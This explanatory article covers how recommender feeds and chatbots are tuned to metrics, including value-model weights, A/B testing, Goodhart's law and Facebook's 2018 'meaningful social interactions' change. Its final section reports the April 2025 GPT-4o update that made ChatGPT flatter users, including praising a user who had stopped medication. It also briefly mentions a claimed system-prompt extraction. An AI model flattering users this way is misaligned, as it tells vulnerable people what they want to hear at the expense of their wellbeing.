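# Auditing the Objectives of Optimised Products: What Metrics Algorithms Pursue and Who Answers for Them

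## What does an optimised product aim at?

An objective audit compares the goal a product serves in practice with the goal its makers state. Such audits matter for products that companies tune by experiment, such as social media feeds, search engines, online shops and chatbots. Engineers choose metrics to raise, use software to search for whatever raises them, and keep the versions that score best, without anyone writing out in advance everything the product will do. The product's aim, so far as it has one, results from these choices, which different people make at different stages.

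Most of the evidence concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts, videos, products, advertisements or other people's accounts. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, notes that a single platform may run many such systems at once, for example for the main feed, comments and notifications, and that their objectives can differ. It is therefore imprecise to refer to a platform's "algorithm" in the singular.

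### How a feed gets its order

Moehring and colleagues divide the work into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a shortlist, using a method that takes little computing power. Ranking scores every item on the shortlist, and re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary aims, such as not showing the same source five times in a row.

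The stages keep the system fast. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025), which reviews 228 papers from industry, observes that a method that takes minutes to return results is impractical however good the results are, so companies save the heavy computation for the shortlist. Pinterest, a site where users collect images, scores about 2,000 candidates for each request, according to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026). The social network X, formerly Twitter, draws candidates both from accounts the user follows and from everywhere else, and ranks them together.

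Ranking begins with predictions. For each candidate, a machine-learning model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to click, like, comment, watch to the end, or take other actions. The choice of actions matters because an action that nobody predicts cannot affect the ranking. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). Predictions don't have to be about engagement, which means what users do with items. Moehring and colleagues also mention predicted answers to survey questions ("Is this item worth your time?") and scores for how informative or spam-like an item is.

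### The value model

To turn several predictions into one order, the system needs an exchange rate between, say, a like and a comment. The value model supplies it. This is a formula that multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Suppose an algorithm has to rank two posts for one user. Post A has a 0.10 chance of getting a like and a 0.01 chance of getting a comment. Post B, which may be more contentious, has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment. Engineers set the value of a like at 1 and have to choose the value of a comment.

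| Worth of a comment | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | tie |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | B |

B scores 0.06 lower than A on likes and 0.02 higher on comments, so it ranks above A once the weight on comments exceeds 3. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in every row. An engineer who changes that weight from 2 to 4 in a configuration file changes what people see, and probably also what authors write once they notice which posts do well.

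X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a predicted like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a share by copied link 20. A reply is therefore worth ten likes, well above the threshold of 3, so X's weights would rank B (0.17) above A (0.10) if the two posts differed in nothing else. Earlier weights favoured conversation even more. In Twitter's 2023 code release, a reply that the post's author answered was worth 150 likes, according to CSMaP's *what can we learn from twitters open source algorithm*.

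Some of X's weights are negative. A predicted report to the moderators has a weight of −234, which X multiplies by the probability that this viewer will report the post. That probability is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. If a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.02. Some readers of the code concluded from the weights alone that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them.

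The formula also does not fully determine the order. Antipov reports that X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If the user followed the account behind A but not the one behind B, a comment would have to be worth 5.6 likes, rather than 3, before B ranked first. The weights change too. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's own reading of the public code, reports that by December 2026 the weight for a click on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, while a like stood at 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, so on those figures the penalty shrank slightly, from about 86 likes to about 79.

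Engineers openly describe the weights as business judgements. *SilverTorch* (2025), a paper on large-scale recommendation, describes user actions "weighted by their relative importance to business objectives", and *ReAlign* (2026) has a "manually specified business importance weight" for each kind of engagement. Shops also use weights. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) scores each product on a weighted mix of predicted clicks, basket additions, purchases and relevance to the search query. The four weights add up to one, so raising the weight on purchases means lowering at least one of the others.

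Machines can do part of this work. Zhou and colleagues built a system at Pinterest that picks weights for each request from 49 combinations, pairing one of seven weights for saving an image with one of seven for being shown related images. It learned from randomised traffic which combination produces the most of either outcome in which circumstances. People still set the objective in such a system, but they do so by choosing the two outcomes to reward and a parameter between 0 and 1 that fixes how much one counts against the other. Moehring and colleagues describe another design, in which engineers assign a value to each past action by rule and then train a neural network on those values to predict the worth of showing an item. No weights are visible at ranking time, so anyone looking for the objective has to examine the training labels.

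A chatbot composes its answers instead of ranking a shortlist, so reward signals take the place of a feed's weights. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some of a model's outputs more likely than others. It may come from people who compare two answers, from users who press a thumbs-up button, or from a second model that imitates such judgements. Developers who combine several signals must decide how much each one counts. Giving more weight to thumbs-up ratings can change a chatbot's manner, much as giving more weight to comments changes a feed. OpenAI discovered this in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The choice is harder to reverse in a chatbot, because a new weight in a feed takes effect at the next request, whereas a reward signal works through training and leaves no single number in the finished model to turn back down.

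### Tests, launches and team goals

A model's predictions cannot show whether changing a weight improved the product, because users may respond in ways the model did not predict. Companies therefore run A/B tests, in which they give the changed product to a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with users of the unchanged one. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Zou and Sun consider such tests so necessary to applied work that they excluded from their survey any paper without one.

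A test of a product change measures many things, and the results seldom all move in the same direction. A company can therefore choose an overall evaluation criterion in advance, the single metric it uses to decide whether the change succeeded. This may be a simple count, such as the number of days per month a user returns, or a combination of several metrics. The company can also set guardrail metrics, such as crashes and loading time, which a change must not worsen even if it improves the main metric.

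Suppose a team raises the comment weight from 2 to 4. Posts like B rank higher, and after two weeks the users in the test group open the app 0.5% more often and report 3% more posts. If visits are the criterion, the change passes unless someone has made reports a guardrail metric. The launch decision, the choice to release a tested change to all users, can therefore depend on a list of metrics that someone drew up months earlier with other changes in mind.

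In practice, the process is often less orderly. Zhou and colleagues write that decision-makers have to choose between results in which one metric gains and another loses, without a clear view of which other compromises were possible. They add that a new set of weights often takes weeks to months to go from idea to launch. The metrics companies pursue depend on the industry. Zou and Sun find that shops typically try to maximise the total value of goods sold, while news and music services aim for time spent and loyalty, which they can later turn into subscriptions or advertising. Moehring and colleagues name retention and time spent as two key metrics for TikTok.

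The people who propose and approve changes have targets of their own. Many technology companies write these as "objectives and key results", a format in which a team states an aim in words and attaches a few numbers to judge it by at the end of the quarter. The objective might be to make the home feed worth coming back to, and the key result a 2% rise in weekly visits per user. Managers can score only the key result. If bonuses or promotions depend on it, the team has good reason to spend its time on ideas likely to increase visits, so the target shapes the product before any test begins. Moehring and colleagues hold that companies reward product teams for showing short-term gains in usage, and they want platforms to disclose the metrics used to judge those teams. Their claim about rewards is an informed judgement by people who know the industry, not a measurement, and the influence of such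 rewards presumably varies a good deal between companies.

### How wide the range of goals is

The goals discussed so far have all been versions of use and sales. In *Recommendation Power* (2026), the legal scholar Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz, both at the University of Mannheim, set out a much longer list. Their benchmark is independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend. They list fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to recommend something else.

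Six of these aim at immediate gain: earning from other firms' sales, selling the platform's own offers, extracting more money from users, selling prominence to sponsors, creating space for advertisements, and learning users' preferences. Five aim at later gain: engaging and retaining users, shaping how they perceive things, steering demand to suit the platform's operations, making users dependent on the platform's other products, and protecting its position as the gateway between users and sellers. The remaining four are persuasion on behalf of third parties, ideological and social influence, welfare and the public interest, and the safety and integrity of the platform.

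Engagement is one of fifteen objectives on the list, though it dominates public debate about feeds. Some of the others are respectable reasons to depart from independent advice. For example, a platform pursues safety when it ranks a dangerous product lower for everyone, including customers who would have liked it.

*Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), a companion paper, uses a small model to show how one parameter can decide whose interest a ranking serves. Each offer's score is v − αp, where v is the platform's estimate of the offer's worth to the user, p is the price, and α is a number the platform sets. Suppose one hotel room is worth 100 to the user and costs 80, and another is worth 90 and costs 60. With α at 0, the ranking ignores price and the first room wins, 100 to 90. With α at 1, it ranks by what the user gains after paying, and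 the second room wins, 30 to 20. The order switches at α = 0.5.

Franck and Peitz work out how α relates to the weight a platform gives the buyer. Suppose the platform ranks offers by a weighted sum of the buyer's gain and the seller's profit, with weights λ and 1 − λ. If all sellers have the same costs, this gives the same order as the simple score with α = 2 − 1/λ. Full weight on the buyer makes α equal to 1, and equal weights make it 0. The crossover in the hotel example corresponds to a weight of two thirds on the buyer. If the buyer's weight is below one half, α is negative, and a higher price moves an offer up the list.

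Working backwards from a ranking to its purpose is much harder because, as Franck and Peitz stress, the same practice can serve different purposes. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe YouTube's best-known change of metric, around 2011 and 2012, from the rate at which people clicked on videos to the time they spent watching. One explanation is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watching time was a better sign that people wanted a video. Another is that watching time converts directly into advertising. Both explanations can be true, and the metric is the same under either. Gamba and colleagues call this kind of choice "a political choice embedded in a loss function", where the loss function is the quantity that training reduces.

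### Five places to look

The question of what a product aims at can have five different answers, depending on where one looks.

1. **The stated purpose** is what the company tells its users, investors and staff. When X released its ranking code, its vice president of product, Keith Coleman, spoke of building a system that people like and trust and that feels fair, as reported by Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*.
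2. **The value model**, or in a chatbot the set of reward signals, is what the software computes. None of the weights that Antipov lists attaches to trust or fairness as such, though predicted blocks and reports may pick up some of their absence.
3. **The launch criterion** is the overall evaluation criterion together with the guardrail metrics. It need not match the value model. Pinterest's new system learns from saves and related images, but Zhou and colleagues present as their headline result a 0.13% rise in "successful sessions", a core engagement metric at the company.
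4. **The team targets** are the numbers on which pay and promotion depend.
5. **The resulting behaviour** is what users end up seeing or hearing, and it can have features that nobody put into a formula. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, argues that people end intense experiences sooner, pleasant or not, and that platforms which maximise watching time, such as YouTube, therefore tend to recommend low-intensity content.

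An objective audit compares these five with one another. Comparing the first with the last shows whether the product does what its makers say it is for, and the three in between help to find where the two diverge. Imagine a social network that promises good conversation, gives comments a high weight, launches whatever raises visits, pays its teams for visits, and fills its users' feeds with quarrels. Lowering the weight on comments would fix only the value model. As long as the launch criterion and the pay still depend on visits, the teams may well find another way to raise them in the next round of tests, with or without quarrels.

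Agreement among all five does not show that the goal is good. All five would agree at a company that openly set out to take as much of its users' time as it could, and built and paid for exactly that. Judging the goal itself requires a standard from outside the company. Candidates include independent advice and long-term user value, which Moehring and colleagues define by what users prefer when they deliberate and look ahead, rather than what they reach for on impulse.

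## Why does a metric come apart from its purpose?

Long-term user value is hard to measure because people may not know for months whether a product did them any good. Even a company that wanted to maximise it would have to use a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for an outcome that is slow or hard to measure. The designers of early news recommenders, for example, treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the story. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems, points out that clickbait exists only because people can click on stories they don't value.

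The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too sweeping, because the damage depends on how the measure's errors are distributed, and in some cases pursuing an imperfect measure works quite well.

### Selecting on a noisy score

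Say a team tests thousands of changes to a feed and gives each one a score, M. Part of the score, G, is the change's real contribution to the goal, and the rest is error:

M = G + error

The error covers everything that moves the score without serving the goal, such as luck in the sample or clicks that people regret. Suppose that G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same variance. If a change scores 10, then on average 5 points come from G and 5 from error, because the two have the same distribution. A team that expects a gain of 10 will on average get only 5, but that is still more than the 2 it could expect from a change that scored 4.

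If the variances differ, the real share of a high score is the variance of G divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error's variance is three times that of G, only a quarter of the score is real. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the calculation to cases where merit and error are correlated. If a is the variance of G, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together, then the real share of a very high score is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This is still one half whenever a equals b. The paper calls this kind of case benign because average merit keeps rising as the team raises the required score.

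Even so, the score is less informative among high-scoring changes. If merit and the rest of the score have equal variances and no covariance, the correlation between score and merit is 0.71 across all changes. Among changes above a high threshold, the correlation is much lower, and it roughly halves each time the threshold doubles. The metric is therefore good at weeding out bad ideas but poor at choosing among the best few.

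All this relies on the normal distribution, which makes extreme errors very rare. Shares and comments usually follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most posts get few and a handful get an enormous number. Suppose that merit hardly ever exceeds 4 points, but that one post in ten thousand sets off a quarrel worth 100 points, regardless of its merit. Nearly every post that scores above 50 got there through a quarrel, so these posts are on average no better than posts picked at random, and raising the threshold further does not select better ones. Earlier mathematical work had found this pattern for heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal.

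The outcome is worse if bad posts are more likely to start quarrels. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which G averages 1 and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where G is smallest. In one version, posts that score above 20 have an average merit of about 1/400, and those above 40 about 1/1,600, so selecting harder gets the team less of its goal. The proof covers one family of distributions, not heavy tails in general. Within that family, G falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the danger of a metric depends not only on the weight of the tail but also on whether the extreme errors fall on the worst items.

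A company rarely knows in advance when more optimisation will turn harmful. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot predict this point if they cannot describe the error mathematically. They are writing about general-purpose AI, and conclude that its development needs a principled limit on optimisation. The difficulty of predicting when harm will begin seems to apply to feeds too. They also claim that the harmful case is plausibly the default, but this has less support. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave to future work the question of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

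### Wants that people would disown

Engagement is an imperfect measure of what users want, and more data won't fix this, because people do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

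Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective, and count the reflective one's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item in a feed, the impulsive side moves on to the next with probability p, before the reflective side has any say. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it stays interested with probability q.

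A session therefore has two phases. The user first sees 1/(1 − q) items on average that she wants to see, each with a net value of v − W. She then sees p/(1 − p) further items on impulse, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected value is negative. With W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.75, the user wants four items per session, and the results depend on moreishness as follows.

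| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.89 (8/9) | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that judged its changes by session length would approve every step from the first row to the fourth, even though each step would leave the user worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the user's value is always zero at the point of maximum engagement. If moreishness increases any further, she quits without warning. In a real population, where p and v differ from person to person, the departures would presumably be spread out and harder to notice.

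You also can't tell from session length which change the company has made. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from four items to five and lowers its value from 8 to 7. Raising q to 0.8 while p stays at 0 also gives five items, but raises the value to 10. The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that a well-meaning outsider would make the same mistake if they used the same behavioural data to reorder the feed with a browser plugin.

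Moreishness is not always bad, however, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v rises from 3 to 3 + p in the example, the user does best at p = 0.5, where the session is worth 9 to her. Engagement peaks at p = 0.92, where she views nearly 16 items and the session is worth nothing to her. Maximising engagement can also fail people who are not acting on impulse, by making them take longer to get what they came for. They might have to watch a series of instructional videos, for example, when one short video would have been enough.

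Users could try to correct what the company infers about their preferences by resisting their impulses. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines how much resistance this takes, using the example of someone who wants calm music while working. Suppose that lively music keeps her listening three times as long as calm music does. Even if she always accepts calm music, she has to refuse lively music more than two times in three before an algorithm that maximises listening time will switch to calm music. This is harder if the algorithm's default reflects the behaviour of other users whose interests differ from hers.

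### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, said the aim was for people to connect more with each other and spend less time "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

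The company also had a second reason, which it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that original posts had declined for years before that. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives were compatible. As an employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

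Staff had little more than a month to turn "meaningful" into numbers. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights thus reflected both what people said they valued and what kept them posting. The resulting metric, known inside the company as MSI, gave these points in the first half of 2018:

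| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for replies to invitations. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

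"Significant" referred to length or format. A comment needed at least five distinct tokens (roughly, words), so a message of condolence and an insult of equal length both scored 30 points. An insult from a stranger still scored 9, the same as nine likes at full weight. Many survey respondents had placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a plain reshare counted five times as much as a like.

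The change worked by most of Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, although a 2019 research note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

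The trouble was in public content. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on self-care were not. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so it had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's researchers found support for the claim. A memo that November reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that a check of 13 other popular publishers and domains showed the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Data scientists also found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar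 complaints, which makes the claim harder to dismiss as one party's excuse.

Facebook's tests on users suggested milder effects. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 test in which the change raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group whom Facebook had exempted for six months. But repeated surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. These results don't refute the complaints from publishers and parties. When a party turns negative, exempted users see this too, so comparing the two groups cannot reveal that shift.

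Facebook acted fastest where the change reduced usage. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they had switched 11 countries to a mixture with more video. Facebook took longer to address the political side effects. Staff eventually focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking that raised a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020.

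Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other subjects. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The metric meant to represent meaningful interaction had in effect become a guardrail metric that blocked a repair. Facebook did not remove all weight on predicted comments and shares from the ranking of civic posts until 2021, Cunningham and colleagues report.

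Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in steps, from 5 points at launch to 1.5 and then, under a plan for October 2020, to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend to outsiders. Facebook said publicly that its ranking had not caused society's divisions, that it had tested several versions before launch, and that people will exploit any optimised system to some extent. The last point is fair, but it does not explain why Facebook made a fix for false content depend on a metric that its own researchers had linked to the problem.

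### The case for engagement

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that ranking by engagement often makes a better product. He argued that people who return to something for months or years probably get value from it, and that people spend more time on things that matter to them. Stray co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues with other researchers and industry staff, and it came out of a workshop with participants from seven large platforms.

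There is strong evidence that engagement ranking keeps people using a product. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ranked feeds in such comparisons also contain quality filters and other terms, so the differences can't be attributed to engagement predictions alone. Workshop participants added that effortful actions, such as long comments and reposts with text, tend to predict retention better than quick ones. By that standard, it was quite sensible for Facebook to give a substantial comment 30 points, but those points were a better proxy for whether people would come back than for whether an exchange had meant anything to them.

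Chronological order favours whoever posts most often, which Moehring and colleagues say naturally rewards spam-like behaviour. In the 2020 experiment, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, though the quality filters in the ranked feeds may again explain much of the difference.

Retention is limited evidence of a product's value. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a returning user is better evidence of value than a long session. But the user in the fourth row of the table also keeps returning, to a product that is worth nothing to her on balance. Retention shows that a product is no worse than the alternative only if people return deliberately, rather than on impulse because of notifications or habit. Even then, it does not show how much better the product could be.

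Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues object that ranking helps create it, because authors adapt their posts to whatever gets engagement. An internal analysis in 2020 found that the posts with the widest reach on Facebook were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world" by users. Ranking may also have affected friendships. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee called the evidence for ranked feeds "extensive, and nearly universal", but argued that they let people add friends they did not care about without any drawback and discouraged personal posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

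Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A specialised service might meet those conditions, but a general feed that mixes family news with political quarrels probably doesn't. Consistent with this, workshop participants reported that engagement and quality conflict more sharply in political and health content, and two platforms besides Facebook said they rank such content differently.

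The main alternative is to ask people. Meta, for example, predicts how users would answer its "worth your time" survey and includes those predictions in its ranking. The predictions are also noisy proxies. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers.

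## Why did OpenAI's tests approve a flattering ChatGPT?

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers are another way to ask people what they value. In April 2025, feedback from these buttons helped to produce a model that OpenAI began to withdraw four days after its release. An update had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. One user reported telling it that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. It answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US agencies, collects this and similar reports.

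OpenAI had ruled out such behaviour in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with the words "don't be sycophantic". ChatGPT flattered users anyway, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how that happened. The company is reporting on its own failure, but it admits a good deal.

### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated it for launch. The reward signals in the last stage of training include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

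The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, how recent the training data was, and ChatGPT's memory, which is what it retains about a user from earlier conversations. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of the feedback changes. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

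A signal can lose influence even if it doesn't change, because another signal is given more weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal is added with a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. The order switches at a weight of 0.5, so two changes that each reduce the candid answer's lead can pass tests separately but reverse the order when combined.

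In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part", but it gave no figures for how much each contributed. The system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". According to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the text of that message, which supposedly told the model to "match the user's vibe".

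### What each check measured

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, in which a model answers fixed sets of test questions. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

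Methods of testing for sycophancy had existed since at least 2022, when OpenAI's rival Anthropic built one. OpenAI may also have had some of the tools itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the case of a user named Brooks, with whom ChatGPT had agreed excessively. He told Fortune (2025) that the company already had classifiers, programs that label text, that could detect some of this behaviour.

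The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health, and OpenAI checked its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. A sycophantic model can harm a well-meaning user by agreeing with them, and these tests largely did not cover such harm. OpenAI also measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but used those measures more to track progress than to block releases.

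Human testers came closer to spotting the problem. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model at length in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. But according to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions, and some testers worried more about a change in tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small share of users in an A/B test. The company looked at thumbs ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the new model. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because A/B tests protect against luck in the choice of users but not against a mistake that most users share. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up, so if people overrate flattery when they press the button, that error raises the score in both training and the test.

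### The launch decision and the rollback

The update had good test results, but some testers had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend at the time, because the objections were vague and a company that stopped for every vague objection would release very little. But OpenAI also admitted that it reviewed behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks. It has not said who made the decision. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what score a model needed to pass, and noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged any independent check of its fixes.

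The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which takes effect quickly but, as OpenAI later explained, alters a model's answers less than further training does. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

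### What employees told the New York Times

Seven months later, the New York Times published a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four unnamed employees said users preferred the answers of the winning version, which came to be known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

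OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that return rates helped HH to win. In its account, it mentions only "usage patterns", which it looks at in A/B tests generally. It has confirmed that it does track return rates. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that this was "controversial at the time". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

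The two accounts differ most on the testers. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH off, and the article describes the model as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, some staff had identified the problem before the launch, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. Perhaps the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The difference matters because a company is harder to excuse for overruling staff who have correctly identified a problem than for overruling staff who are only vaguely uneasy.

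The reporters are also firmer than OpenAI about the cause, though the two accounts agree. They write that after the rollback, teams examined HH's components and found that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

The rollback to a late-March version, known internally as GG, did not solve the whole problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that compares HH with GG can show only whether HH is worse, so it would have missed any flattery already present in GG. In March, Altman and other executives had received a series of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, confirmed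 on the record that these emails alerted the company to the behaviour.

### What became of the promised reforms

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat personality, deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, improve its A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

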